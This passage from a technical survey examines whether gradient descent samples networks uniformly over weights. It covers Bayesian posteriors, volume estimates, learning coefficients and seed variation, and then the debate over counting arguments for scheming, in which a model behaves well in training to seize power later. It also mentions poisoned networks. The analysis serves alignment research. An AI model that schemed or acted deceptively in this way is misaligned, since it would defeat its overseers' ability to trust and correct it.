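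Some of the difference may come from the prior rather than the optimiser. For a unit with 144 inputs, Kaiming initialisation draws weights with a variance of 2/144, or about 0.014, compared with 0.2 in this prior. Some patterns of pixels hardly vary across the training photographs, so the weights that respond to them barely affect the training loss and are spread almost as widely in the posterior as in the prior. If a corruption produces such a pattern, these weights could add large random amounts to the outputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior's variance made little difference to accuracy on ordinary test data, but that doesn't rule out an effect on corrupted images.

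The comparison is also weak evidence about whole functions. Suppose half of the posterior's networks label two images both "cat" and the other half label them both "dog". If half of SGD's networks labeled the first image "cat" and the second "dog", and the other half did the reverse, the average predictions for each image would match perfectly even though the two distributions had no function in common.

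Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) cannot guarantee that it has found every important region of weight space. On a standard convergence check, about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 looked similar across chains, but some individual weights did not, so the chains had explored different parts of weight space.

### Posteriors that work better when sharpened

In their 2020 study, Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single SGD network. Its predictions improved when they sharpened it:

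p_T(θ|S) ∝ (e^(−total loss) × p(θ))^(1/T).

T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and researchers call a posterior with T below 1 "cold". If one weight setting is 1.5 times as probable as another at T = 1, it is about 58 times (1.5^10) as probable at T = 0.1. If only a cold posterior performs as well as SGD, then SGD can't be sampling the ordinary one.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of images. When they ran the code from the 2020 study without augmentation, the effect disappeared. On film reviews, where they used no augmentation, the ordinary posterior predicted better than every colder or warmer one they tried, and better than SGD. Sharpening still helped when the test inputs contained noise.

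Engineers routinely train image networks with data augmentation, and these networks have no agreed posterior to compare SGD with. The augmented copies act like extra data, which would justify a sharper posterior, but they are not independent examples, so it is unclear how much sharper it should be.

A study that replaces the posterior with a sampler that needs less computation than HMC could make SGD look more Bayesian than it is. Such samplers estimate the gradient from small batches and add random noise, so they resemble SGD more than HMC does. The one Wenzel and colleagues designed agreed with HMC on 91.0% of ordinary test images, slightly less often than the average of 50 SGD networks did. On corrupted images, it behaved more like those SGD networks than like HMC.

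### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region of weight space around a trained network in which the predictions stay almost the same. They compare predictions by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Their estimate of the volume takes five steps:

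1. Choose a trained network and a maximum average divergence from its predictions, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).
2. Pick a random direction in weight space.
3. Search for the distance r at which a move in that direction first raises the divergence to the maximum.
4. Work out the volume that this direction represents, which is proportional to r^N for a network with N weights.
5. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

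Moving the weights in some directions never changes the predictions. In a set of small digit images, for example, some pixels are always blank, so their weights can take any value and the region has infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability under the starting distribution. The result is the chance that a randomly initialized network would land in the region.

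This method usually gives far too small a volume. For example, a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But almost every random direction has components along many of the short axes, which limit the distance from the center to the edge to about 1.41. The estimate is then too small by a factor of (10/1.41)^1000, or about 850 orders of magnitude. Averaging over all possible directions would give the correct volume, but that average depends on extremely rare directions that a sample of a few hundred will miss.

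To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions in which the loss seems flat, based on records from the Adam optimizer during training, and correct for the uneven sampling. The average very rarely overshoots the true volume by much, so a larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth. This lets them tell which version is better without knowing the true volume. The method still misses any part of the region that a straight line from the trained network can't reach.

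For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the researchers estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of randomly drawing a network with nearly the same predictions. The volume of weight space occupied by such networks dropped quickly at the start of training and then fell smoothly, as the researchers expected for a network learning more and more detail.

They also "poisoned" an image network with 3.4 million weights by training it to make errors on a separate set of images. It fitted the ordinary training images but generalised badly. Its volume was larger than a normal network's for much of training, but smaller after about 30,000 steps. The smaller volume is what we would expect if SGD is more likely to find networks that occupy more weight space, since ordinary training doesn't produce networks like the poisoned one.

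However, this method measures the volume around one solution, not the total volume of a function, which may have many separate regions. Suppose one function has a single region with probability 10^−100, and another has a million separate regions with probability 10^−103 each. Each region of the second function is a thousand times smaller, but in total the second function is a thousand times more probable. Testing whether SGD samples uniformly over weights requires these totals.

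Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training samples from the exact posterior. If the loss rises ten times as steeply in one direction as in another, the posterior is about 3.2 times narrower in the steep direction. But gradient descent shrinks differences between random starts exponentially, at a rate proportional to the steepness. By the time the spread in the shallow direction has fallen to 37% of its initial value, the spread in the steep direction is about 8,100 times smaller than in the shallow one. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to its size, even though it doesn't sample evenly within each one.

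### How volumes change with more data

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses an earlier version of this estimator, without the correction for flat directions, to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. Here it estimates the volume of the region where the training loss stays below a fixed limit. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so SGD could return it when given only those 60. But training on 60 images gives about 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the full dataset.

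When volumes were measured using only the small training set, the network trained on that set had a much larger volume than those trained on more data. The same was true on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. Poisoned networks also had smaller volumes, sometimes with only 3% of bad examples added.

These results support the idea that training favours solutions that occupy more weight space, as uniform sampling over weights implies. But they count against the volume hypothesis for small training sets, because the best solutions had less volume than the mediocre ones that training found. On this account, more data helps by shrinking the volume of the mediocre solutions until better solutions have the most volume. For one MNIST network, the longest distance to the edge of the region shrank roughly as D^−0.18, where D is the number of training images. Ten times as much data therefore cuts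 this distance by about a third, and the volume by more than 180 orders of magnitude for every 1,000 weights.

The pattern did not hold on two other tasks. With enough data, networks trained to separate the arms of a spiral or to do modular arithmetic had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data. The researchers suggest that there may be many such small regions, with a large total volume. This is possible, and the differences were no larger than those between random seeds. But without a count of the regions, one could use the same explanation to defend the hypothesis against almost any result.

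### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes volume by the rate at which it shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c and m are constants and λ is the local learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the loss limit gets stricter.

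If two weights, a and b, can each range from −1 to 1 and the loss is a² + b², only one point has zero loss, and the area with loss below 0.0001 is about 0.0003. Here λ is 1, half the number of weights. If the loss is instead a²b², it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The area with loss below 0.0001 is then about 0.22, roughly 700 times larger, and λ is 1/2. Neural networks have many directions like those in the second example because many of their weights are redundant.

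With n training examples, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the solution's average loss. If two solutions have the same loss but their coefficients differ by 2, the one with the lower coefficient gains a factor of n² in probability. This is why *Patterning* (2026) describes the coefficient as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss.

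The posterior can also give more probability to a solution with a slightly higher loss. Suppose solution A's average loss is 0.001 higher than solution B's, but its coefficient is 5 lower. Ignoring constant factors, the posterior gives more probability to A until n reaches about 54,500, and more to B after that. Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition.

To estimate λ, researchers run gradient descent with added noise near a trained network and measure how much the loss rises. If the noise corresponds to a temperature of log n, where n is the number of training examples, the total loss rises by about λ log n. With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so an average rise of 0.001 per example, or 1,000 in total, would imply a λ of about 72.

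The results above concern the Bayesian posterior. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. There are reasons to doubt that SGD simply follows the posterior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares the two in a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The solutions that mattered for the posterior also accounted for the plateaus in SGD's loss, and most of the jumps between plateaus seemed to have a matching Bayesian transition. But one Bayesian transition never appeared in training, and the paper finds no necessary relation between Bayesian transitions and those in training.

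A more recent test uses grokking, or delayed generalisation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives exact formulas for λ in two-layer networks that learn modular addition and whose units square their inputs. In the generic case, each active hidden unit adds (d − 1)/2 to λ, where d is the number of its weights. A solution that needs fewer distinct units can therefore have a much lower λ.

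In Cullen and colleagues' account, the network moves from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising one with a low coefficient. In their experiments, estimates of the coefficient from the training data alone tracked the start of generalisation. This suggests that SGD eventually moves to the solution with the higher posterior probability. But the theory doesn't predict how long this takes, which they treat as a separate question about the optimiser.

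*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* seems to contradict this account, since the volume around its grokking networks fell steadily as they learned to generalise. Both findings can be right, because a lower coefficient doesn't guarantee a larger volume at a given loss limit. Suppose the volumes of two solutions are 10^−4 × ε and ε³, so that the first has the lower coefficient. The second volume is 100 times larger at a limit of 0.1, but the first is 100 times larger at 0.001. The studies also used different networks, and neither measures the total volume of all generalising solutions, which was large in the density estimates by Zhang, Shang and colleagues.

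*You Are What You Eat* (2025) discusses transformers trained to do regression from examples in their input. It interprets their training as a sign that more steps of SGD have a similar effect to conditioning the posterior on more data. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which reports the experiments, attributes the similarity to a principle that is still unknown.

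*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that gradient descent with added random noise drifts along the set of perfect solutions towards the more degenerate ones, where the weights can move in more directions while the loss stays at zero. Plain SGD may not do this, because with the squared loss its noise disappears at a perfect fit. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) argues that SGD settles into a modified posterior, in which a solution's probability also depends on how easily SGD can reach it. If so, SGD would depart from uniform sampling over weights in a predictable way.

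### Training the same language model again

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, further trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

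The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On another type of sentence, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

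These results conflict with uniform sampling over functions, which would almost always give scores between 45% and 55% on 1,000 of the unusual sentences. A score as low as 0% means that a copy repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, as it would if it followed a rule. Training seems to produce one of a few broad rules rather than set the label for each sentence separately. Tests with deliberately ambiguous training data show similar splits.

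But the spread of scores doesn't show whether SGD follows the posterior. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training favours many solutions equally, so small random differences decide which one it reaches. The experiment doesn't measure the posterior, which could be spread just as widely over the same rules or concentrated almost entirely on one. In the second case, SGD would differ from it greatly. The experiment also starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant prior is not the usual distribution over random weights.

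Some evidence suggests that the rules correspond to separate regions of weight space. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that handled the swapped sentences well lay in different low-loss regions from those that relied on shortcuts. If training sampled uniformly over weights, the number of copies in each group should be proportional to the total volume of that group's regions, but these studies don't estimate the volumes.

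Smaller differences between seeds can be misleading. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) covers 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a sentence-pair task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but most of this came from the limited number of test sentences. The estimated variation in true error was only 0.21 points, compared with 2.08 points for the larger model. Two runs can therefore have different test scores without differing in overall quality, though this can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

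Repeating the full pretraining of a language model takes much more computation. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs for each of five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Performance on standard tasks, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Models with similar scores on standard tasks can still differ greatly on unusual inputs, as the BERT experiment showed.

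Ten runs can also easily miss rare outcomes. If 10% of runs led to some behaviour, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten showed it. With 100 runs, the chance falls to about 0.003%. Even analysing finished models can take a lot of computing power, and *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses only five of the ten Pythia seeds for this reason.

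### Pretrained and reinforcement-trained language models

Researchers have measured the volume around individual language models with 31 million weights during pretraining, and the variation between seeds in models with up to 410 million. Levine reports that methods related to the local learning coefficient have identified tens of thousands of possible structures inside a model with more than a billion weights. None of these studies samples the posterior of a pretrained language model or estimates the total volume of the functions it could have learned, so they can't show whether pretraining samples uniformly over weights.

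The hypothesis needs restating for language models. Many different words can follow the same text, so a language model can't predict every training example perfectly, and there are no perfectly fitting functions to sample from. The posterior that Izmailov and colleagues used avoids this problem because it weights networks by their loss. But it requires a choice of temperature, and the debate over cold posteriors shows that this choice can matter a lot.

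Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. It trains a model by scoring the model's own outputs, so two runs can see different data even if they start with the same tasks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the theory by replacing the loss with regret, which is how much less reward a model gets than the best possible behaviour would. The paper derives predictions about when training should move from one kind of solution to another, and proposes them as tests for SGD. None of the measurements above (of the posterior, volume and variation between seeds) come from a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

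## The dispute over counting arguments about AI goals

Some researchers fear that training could produce an AI system that behaves well during training only because doing so will help it gain power later. They call this scheming, or deceptive alignment. A central reason for expecting it, known as the counting argument, is that far more goals would lead a capable system to scheme than would lead it to behave well for other reasons, so training will probably produce a system with one of the goals that lead to scheming. Whether this follows depends on how training selects among the networks that fit the data.

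### The strict and the hazy argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during each training episode. The model could score highly because it values coins in the episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, and would collect coins because a high score serves that goal. In this sense there are "more" schemers that score highly, so according to the argument, SGD will probably select one.

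Carlsmith does not fully accept this argument, which he calls the strict counting argument, because it treats SGD as if every high-scoring model were equally likely. SGD may favour some kinds of model over others. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility that it produces a schemer deserves substantial weight. He admits that this version is informal and unprincipled.

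He also gives an example of how training could overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose scheming goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to one, and each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals. An advantage for non-schemers worth 100 extra steps would then offset that ratio, and 100 steps is a small part of a large training run. But the steps help only if they eliminate schemers faster than non-schemers. If both do equally well on every training example, the examples eliminate neither, and the advantage has to come from architectural or optimiser bias.

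*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome. Hubinger counts three kinds of well-behaved model, which he names after religious figures. There is essentially one "Christ", which itself has exactly the right values. There are several "Martin Luthers", which follow a Bible and can refer to it in different ways. There are vastly more "Pascals", which can have any long-term goal and obey to avoid punishment.

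Each function corresponds to more than one setting of the weights, since reordering a layer's units leaves the function unchanged. This is true of all three kinds of model, so it doesn't change their ratio. The ratio does depend on whether some kinds leave more of the remaining weights free than others.

### The same argument for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on other inputs. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. The counting argument therefore implies that SGD should select an overfitting network, because there are "more" of them. Since trained networks usually do generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that this form of argument is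 unsound.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. They report that the share of these with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. The trained network generalised, so SGD can't have been sampling uniformly from those functions.

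They add that, by the same reasoning, larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more functions, whereas in practice wider networks usually generalise better. This second point is weaker, because once a network can produce every possible set of answers to the test questions, a uniformly drawn function performs at chance, and extra width can't make it do worse.

The parody defeats the strict argument if "individual models" means functions. In a reply posted a day after the essay, Carlsmith defends the hazy version with a new version of the Bob example. Bob's town now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Carlsmith doubts that learning Bob went golfing last week should much reduce our confidence that he ate at a Chinese restaurant.

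How much the golf trip should change our estimate that Bob chose a Chinese restaurant depends on whether he chooses restaurants the way he chooses leisure activities. Suppose we give equal probability to two habits, picking a venue at random and picking a type of venue at random. The chance of a Chinese restaurant is then 62% before we hear about the golf. The golf trip lowers it to 46% if one habit governs both choices, but doesn't change it if the choices are unrelated. The evidence against uniform sampling over functions is far stronger than one golf trip, but it is relevant to scheming only to the extent that the preference that prevents overfitting also affects which goals training produces.

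Carlsmith therefore wants critics to name that preference. If SGD avoids overfitting because it favours networks with some property, we can ask whether schemers have that property too. A preference for networks that behave similarly in training and testing doesn't obviously exclude schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

### When equal probabilities are justified

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to options when there is no reason to favour any of them. They point out that the rule works for dice because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. The same rule would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner if it were applied to their orientation in space. It would also give every event a 50% chance if it were applied to the two options "it happens" and "it doesn't".

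They also cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes of unknown size. As with the slopes of lines earlier, the probabilities depend on how the problem is described. Assuming that all side lengths are equally likely gives different probabilities than assuming that all volumes are.

To repair the principle of indifference, the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the more fundamental of two quantities, the one that explains the other. In a neural network this would favour weights over functions, because the weights determine the function. But the starting weights don't need the principle, since engineers choose their distribution and a computer draws from it. We don't know where training leads from those weights, or how the resulting networks behave in situations that matter.

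Belrose and Pope argue that Huemer's repair could justify counting goals only if goals explain behaviour rather than the other way round. In some accounts of scheming, an AI has a "goal slot" whose contents could be replaced without changing how the rest of the system works. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such an AI, because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another. They think an AI instead learns many habits suited to different contexts, and that a "goal" is a description people give to the resulting behaviour.

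They give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that a longer search would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning schemes for avoiding lawsuits. This is plausible for a classifier trained on old records. The example is weaker evidence about a system that developers reward for what its plans achieve in the world.

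In the discussion below the essay, Belrose explained that the section on goals is a fallback, needed only if some form of the principle of indifference still holds. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett replied that AI systems can have goals in the ordinary sense without a goal slot, because people will deliberately build them that way. Carlsmith made a similar point about humans, giving the example of a person who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that the flight will take them. Barnett and Carlsmith defend the existence of goals, but the counting argument requires the stronger claim that one goal could be swapped for another with little disruption to the rest of the network.

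### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Hubinger objected that counting functions, as Belrose and Pope had done, is never sound, and that a proper argument counts algorithms, meaning the different ways of computing a function. He illustrated this with data points that lie on a straight line. Many programs compute the line, because one can take the shortest and add any amount of irrelevant code. When these programs are counted, the argument predicts generalisation, even though there may seem to be only one way to learn the line and countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

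The theorems of Buzaglo and colleagues rely on the same kind of slack, and it answers the parody. It also gives up the strict argument's equal weights. If SGD sampled uniformly over weights, the odds of a schemer would be

P_B(schemer|S) / P_B(non-schemer|S) = (N_s × v_s) / (N_n × v_n),

where N_s and N_n are the numbers of functions of each kind that fit the training set S, and v_s and v_n are their average probabilities under the function prior. The strict argument looks at N_s/N_n and assumes that v_s equals v_n. If there are a million schemers for every non-schemer but each schemer needs 20 more bits of its weights to take particular values, then v_s/v_n is 2^−20 and the odds are about even. With 10 extra bits they are nearly 1,000 to one in favour of schemers, and with 30 about 1,000 to one against. Nobody has measured any of these four quantities for scheming.

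Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting and simplicity are equivalent. "The goal is helpfulness" is one entry in a long list of possible goals. "The goal is whatever happens to be in the computer's memory" is a shorter specification, and it covers the whole list. With 20 bits of memory for the goal, for example, the list has about a million entries. If every entry leads the system to scheme and give the right answers in training, they all fit the training data equally well.

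The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but they include both a goal slot and an AI that already schemes competently whatever its goal. Byrnes accepts that most random networks can't deceive anyone, but says the argument concerns powerful AI, which must have acquired the necessary abilities. That step is incomplete because networks that can plan and deceive don't necessarily use those abilities to score well in training, and the ones that do could be a small fraction. Byrnes also grants that deception takes extra computation, since the system has to track both the truth and its story, though he thinks this may matter very little.

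Belrose replied that it is unclear what Hubinger's "algorithms" are. She doubted that there is any fact about which algorithm a network implements beyond its weights and the function they compute. Hubinger's example draws on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction in which a program's probability halves with each extra bit of length. SGD adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, so it doesn't search over programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that Solomonoff induction is a poor model of neural networks in several ways, and said he had used it to expose an error in reasoning about counts.

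Belrose and Hubinger nearly agreed on what a valid count would look like, though neither supplied one. Belrose pointed out that the Gaussian process for very wide networks, which Mingard and colleagues used to approximate the posterior, already provides a suitable prior. Hubinger said he liked this sort of counting argument, but that it is hard to connect such a prior to something like deception.

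### How much a simple goal is worth

If SGD favours simple functions, schemers might have an advantage because they can adopt the simplest goal that leads to scheming. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, which summarises a talk by Hubinger, makes this argument but describes the talk's claims as somewhat speculative. "Simple" also has several meanings in this debate. Carlsmith distinguishes Hubinger's measure, the length of a program that does the same thing as the network, from the number of weights the network itself needs. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, since that would make "simpler hypotheses are more likely" true by definition.

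Carlsmith concludes that the advantage schemers get from simpler goals is plausibly very small. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whether or not it schemes, so a simpler goal saves only the weights that specify which concept is the goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one weight per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model.

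A saving of 50 bits is negligible if simplicity matters because it frees weights for earning more reward, which is the mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing. But the same saving can be decisive if SGD samples uniformly over weights. Each additional bit that a function fixes halves its share of weight space, so a function that fixes 50 fewer bits is 2^50, or about 10^15, times more likely. Carlsmith mentions the work of Mingard and colleagues as possible evidence for such a bias, but says he hasn't investigated it in depth.

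If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, then training on gold coins should produce a model with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because he suspects that the path training takes matters.

Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, in which a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting, because outputting a constant everywhere outside the training set seems simpler than generalising. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to something else doesn't seem simple. The addition example supports him. A program that adds correctly on 992 randomly chosen problems and outputs zero on the rest needs about 18,000 bits to record which problems those were, while a program that always adds needs no such record. A schemer wouldn't need one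 either if it could tell from its situation when to stop cooperating, so this parody doesn't apply to scheming.

Belrose and Pope also give reasons to think that SGD's biases work against scheming. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Experiments by Teney and colleagues support this claim about networks for common architectures. But a trained language model can still reverse its answer when someone adds the word "not" to a question, so a general tendency towards smooth functions is weak evidence that training can't produce one particular sharp change.

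### Arguments for scheming that need no uniform draw

Carlsmith points out that his report also makes two arguments about the path of training. In one, a model first picks up a goal that roughly matches the reward, such as getting gold. Later it learns that it is in training and starts to scheme to protect that goal. In the other, SGD moves an already capable model to the nearest goal that earns the highest reward. Since so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be the nearest. Both arguments still depend partly on the number of goals, but neither assumes that all goals are equally likely.

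Both arguments would fail if the outcome of training did not depend on its path. The evidence is mixed. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD roughly matches the posterior on average over random starts, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas showed that training first on random labels can lead SGD to a network that fits the correct labels but generalises badly. Language models go through several stages of training, so each stage after the first starts from weights that are far from random.

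Barnett finds another route to scheming more plausible, in which developers accidentally reward deceptive models more than honest ones. Schemers would then fit the training signal better, so scheming could arise even if SGD had no bias among equally good solutions. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this possibility without a concrete proposal of how it would happen.

Barnett agrees that the strict argument is very weak but thinks the hazy one provides some weak evidence. He rejects the essay's conclusion that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but a figure that low requires strong evidence against scheming. The essay's evidence against scheming is mainly short remarks about inductive biases, such as the one about smooth functions.

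### The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The dispute resumed after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that AI systems much more capable than humans would kill everyone if developers built them with anything like current methods. Its website says an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book doesn't set out its premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute.

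A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay made a narrower criticism of the explanation on the website, arguing that many functions perform well in training but SGD favours the simpler ones, so the number of functions alone doesn't show that training will go wrong. The reviewer cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than look for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in a few per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go to the coin, although astronomically many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

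Another commenter replied that the argument still holds when the ways of generalising are weighted by a prior. He said that under any prior he could make precise, the unwanted ways of generalising that fit the data and have high prior probability vastly outnumber the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why this wouldn't also rule out image classifiers and chatbots, and what counting adds once the weights are based on simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though nearly every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

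In a weighted count, the weights can matter far more than the number of items. Defenders of the count therefore have to show that unwanted goals have most of the probability, and critics can't assume that these goals have little. The reviewer didn't assume this, and noted that the simplest way to generalise need not be the one developers want. After reading Byrnes's comment, the reviewer lowered their rating of the essay.

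The coin game shows why the evidence about generalisation doesn't settle the dispute. Moving the coin during training worked because the rule "go right" then gave wrong results. A schemer would also do well in the new episodes, so adding them would not remove it. Byrnes also argues that the agents in the coin game were nowhere near capable of scheming, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that are.

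Image experiments have the same limitation. They measure how accurately a network labels new pictures from the same source as the training set. A schemer and a model with the intended goal could both score 98% on such a test and behave differently only when the schemer had something to gain from misbehaving. McCoy and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their copies of BERT, which had similar scores on ordinary tests but differed widely on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

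## Measurements that would tell the hypotheses apart

Most experiments on this question compare the test errors of trained networks with those of random networks that fit the same data. Test error easily rules out uniform sampling over functions, but it separates the other two hypotheses poorly.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table is for an architecture that can produce every labelling of the test inputs. N is the number of functions that fit the training data.

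| | Uniform over functions | Uniform over weights | Optimiser bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on unseen data | Chance level, however much training data there is | Same as random fitting networks | Can be higher or lower than for random fitting networks |
| Optimiser and step size | No effect | No effect | Can change which functions training returns |
| Scale of starting weights | No effect | An effect only if it changes the function prior | Can have an effect even if the function prior stays the same |
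| Margins | Very small, because similar inputs get unrelated labels | Same as random fitting networks | Can be larger or smaller than for random fitting networks |
| Frequency of a function across runs | 1/N, so practically no repeats | Equal to its share of the fitting weights | Above its share for some functions, below it for others |

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) derives the first entry for any number of labels k, showing that each label still has probability 1/k on every unseen input.

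The last column is vaguer than the others because it allows departures in either direction. Theories of particular biases make more specific predictions, such as wide margins for linear classifiers (the maximum-margin theorem) and sparse solutions in diagonal networks (the theory of batch noise). A result that contradicts the middle column is evidence of some optimiser bias, but identifying which one requires a more specific prediction.

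Scherlis and Belrose suggest that some optimisers may fall between the first two columns. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much the network's function changes, rather than how much its weights change. If adaptive optimisers such as Adam approximate this method, they partly counteract the uneven map from weights to functions, and lose some of the preference for simple functions that the map produces. On this view, natural gradient descent itself would lower the loss very efficiently but generalise badly.

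The digit experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't settle this, because all four SGD variants they compared are adaptive. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adam with batches of 32 images also behaved much like RMSprop with batches of 128, so comparing two optimisers at a single batch size can be misleading.

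### Comparing the distributions directly

The most detailed statistic is the log ratio for each function that fits,

R(f) = log2( P_SGD(f|S) / P_B(f|S) ).

It is 0 if training returns f exactly as often as random sampling does, 1 if training returns it twice as often, and −1 if half as often. The total variation distance combines the differences for all functions into one number:

D = ½ Σ |P_SGD(f|S) − P_B(f|S)|.

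This sum equals the D used earlier. The factor of ½ is there because whatever some functions gain, others must lose.

For the threshold unit with 27 settings, trained with the perceptron rule, the numbers are:

| Function that fits | Posterior | After training | Difference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0.800 | 0.815 | +0.015 | +0.03 |
| 1 only on (0,1) | 0.067 | 0.074 | +0.007 | +0.15 |
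| Copy of x2 | 0.067 | 0.074 | +0.007 | +0.15 |
| 1 only on (1,1) | 0.067 | 0.037 | −0.030 | −0.85 |

Ignoring signs, the differences add up to about 0.06, so D is 0.03. Sampling uniformly over functions would give each function a probability of 0.25. The constant 0 would be 0.55 below its posterior probability and the other three functions would be a total of 0.55 above theirs, so D would be 0.55. By this measure, training is far closer to uniform sampling over weights than uniform sampling over functions is.

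D can be tiny even if training returns a rare function far more often than its posterior probability implies. Suppose a function has a posterior probability of one in a million, but training returns it once in a thousand runs. Its log ratio is about 10, but it adds only about 0.0005 to D. Anyone concerned with rare outcomes therefore needs the log ratios as well as D.

Average accuracy is less informative than either statistic. If the correct answer in the threshold example is the constant 0, the expected error on the unseen inputs is 13.0% after training and 13.3% under the posterior, a gap of 0.4 percentage points, while D is 3 points. The gap can even be zero when D is 1. This happens if one method always mislabels only the third test image and the other always mislabels only the seventh, because they have the same accuracy but never return the same function.

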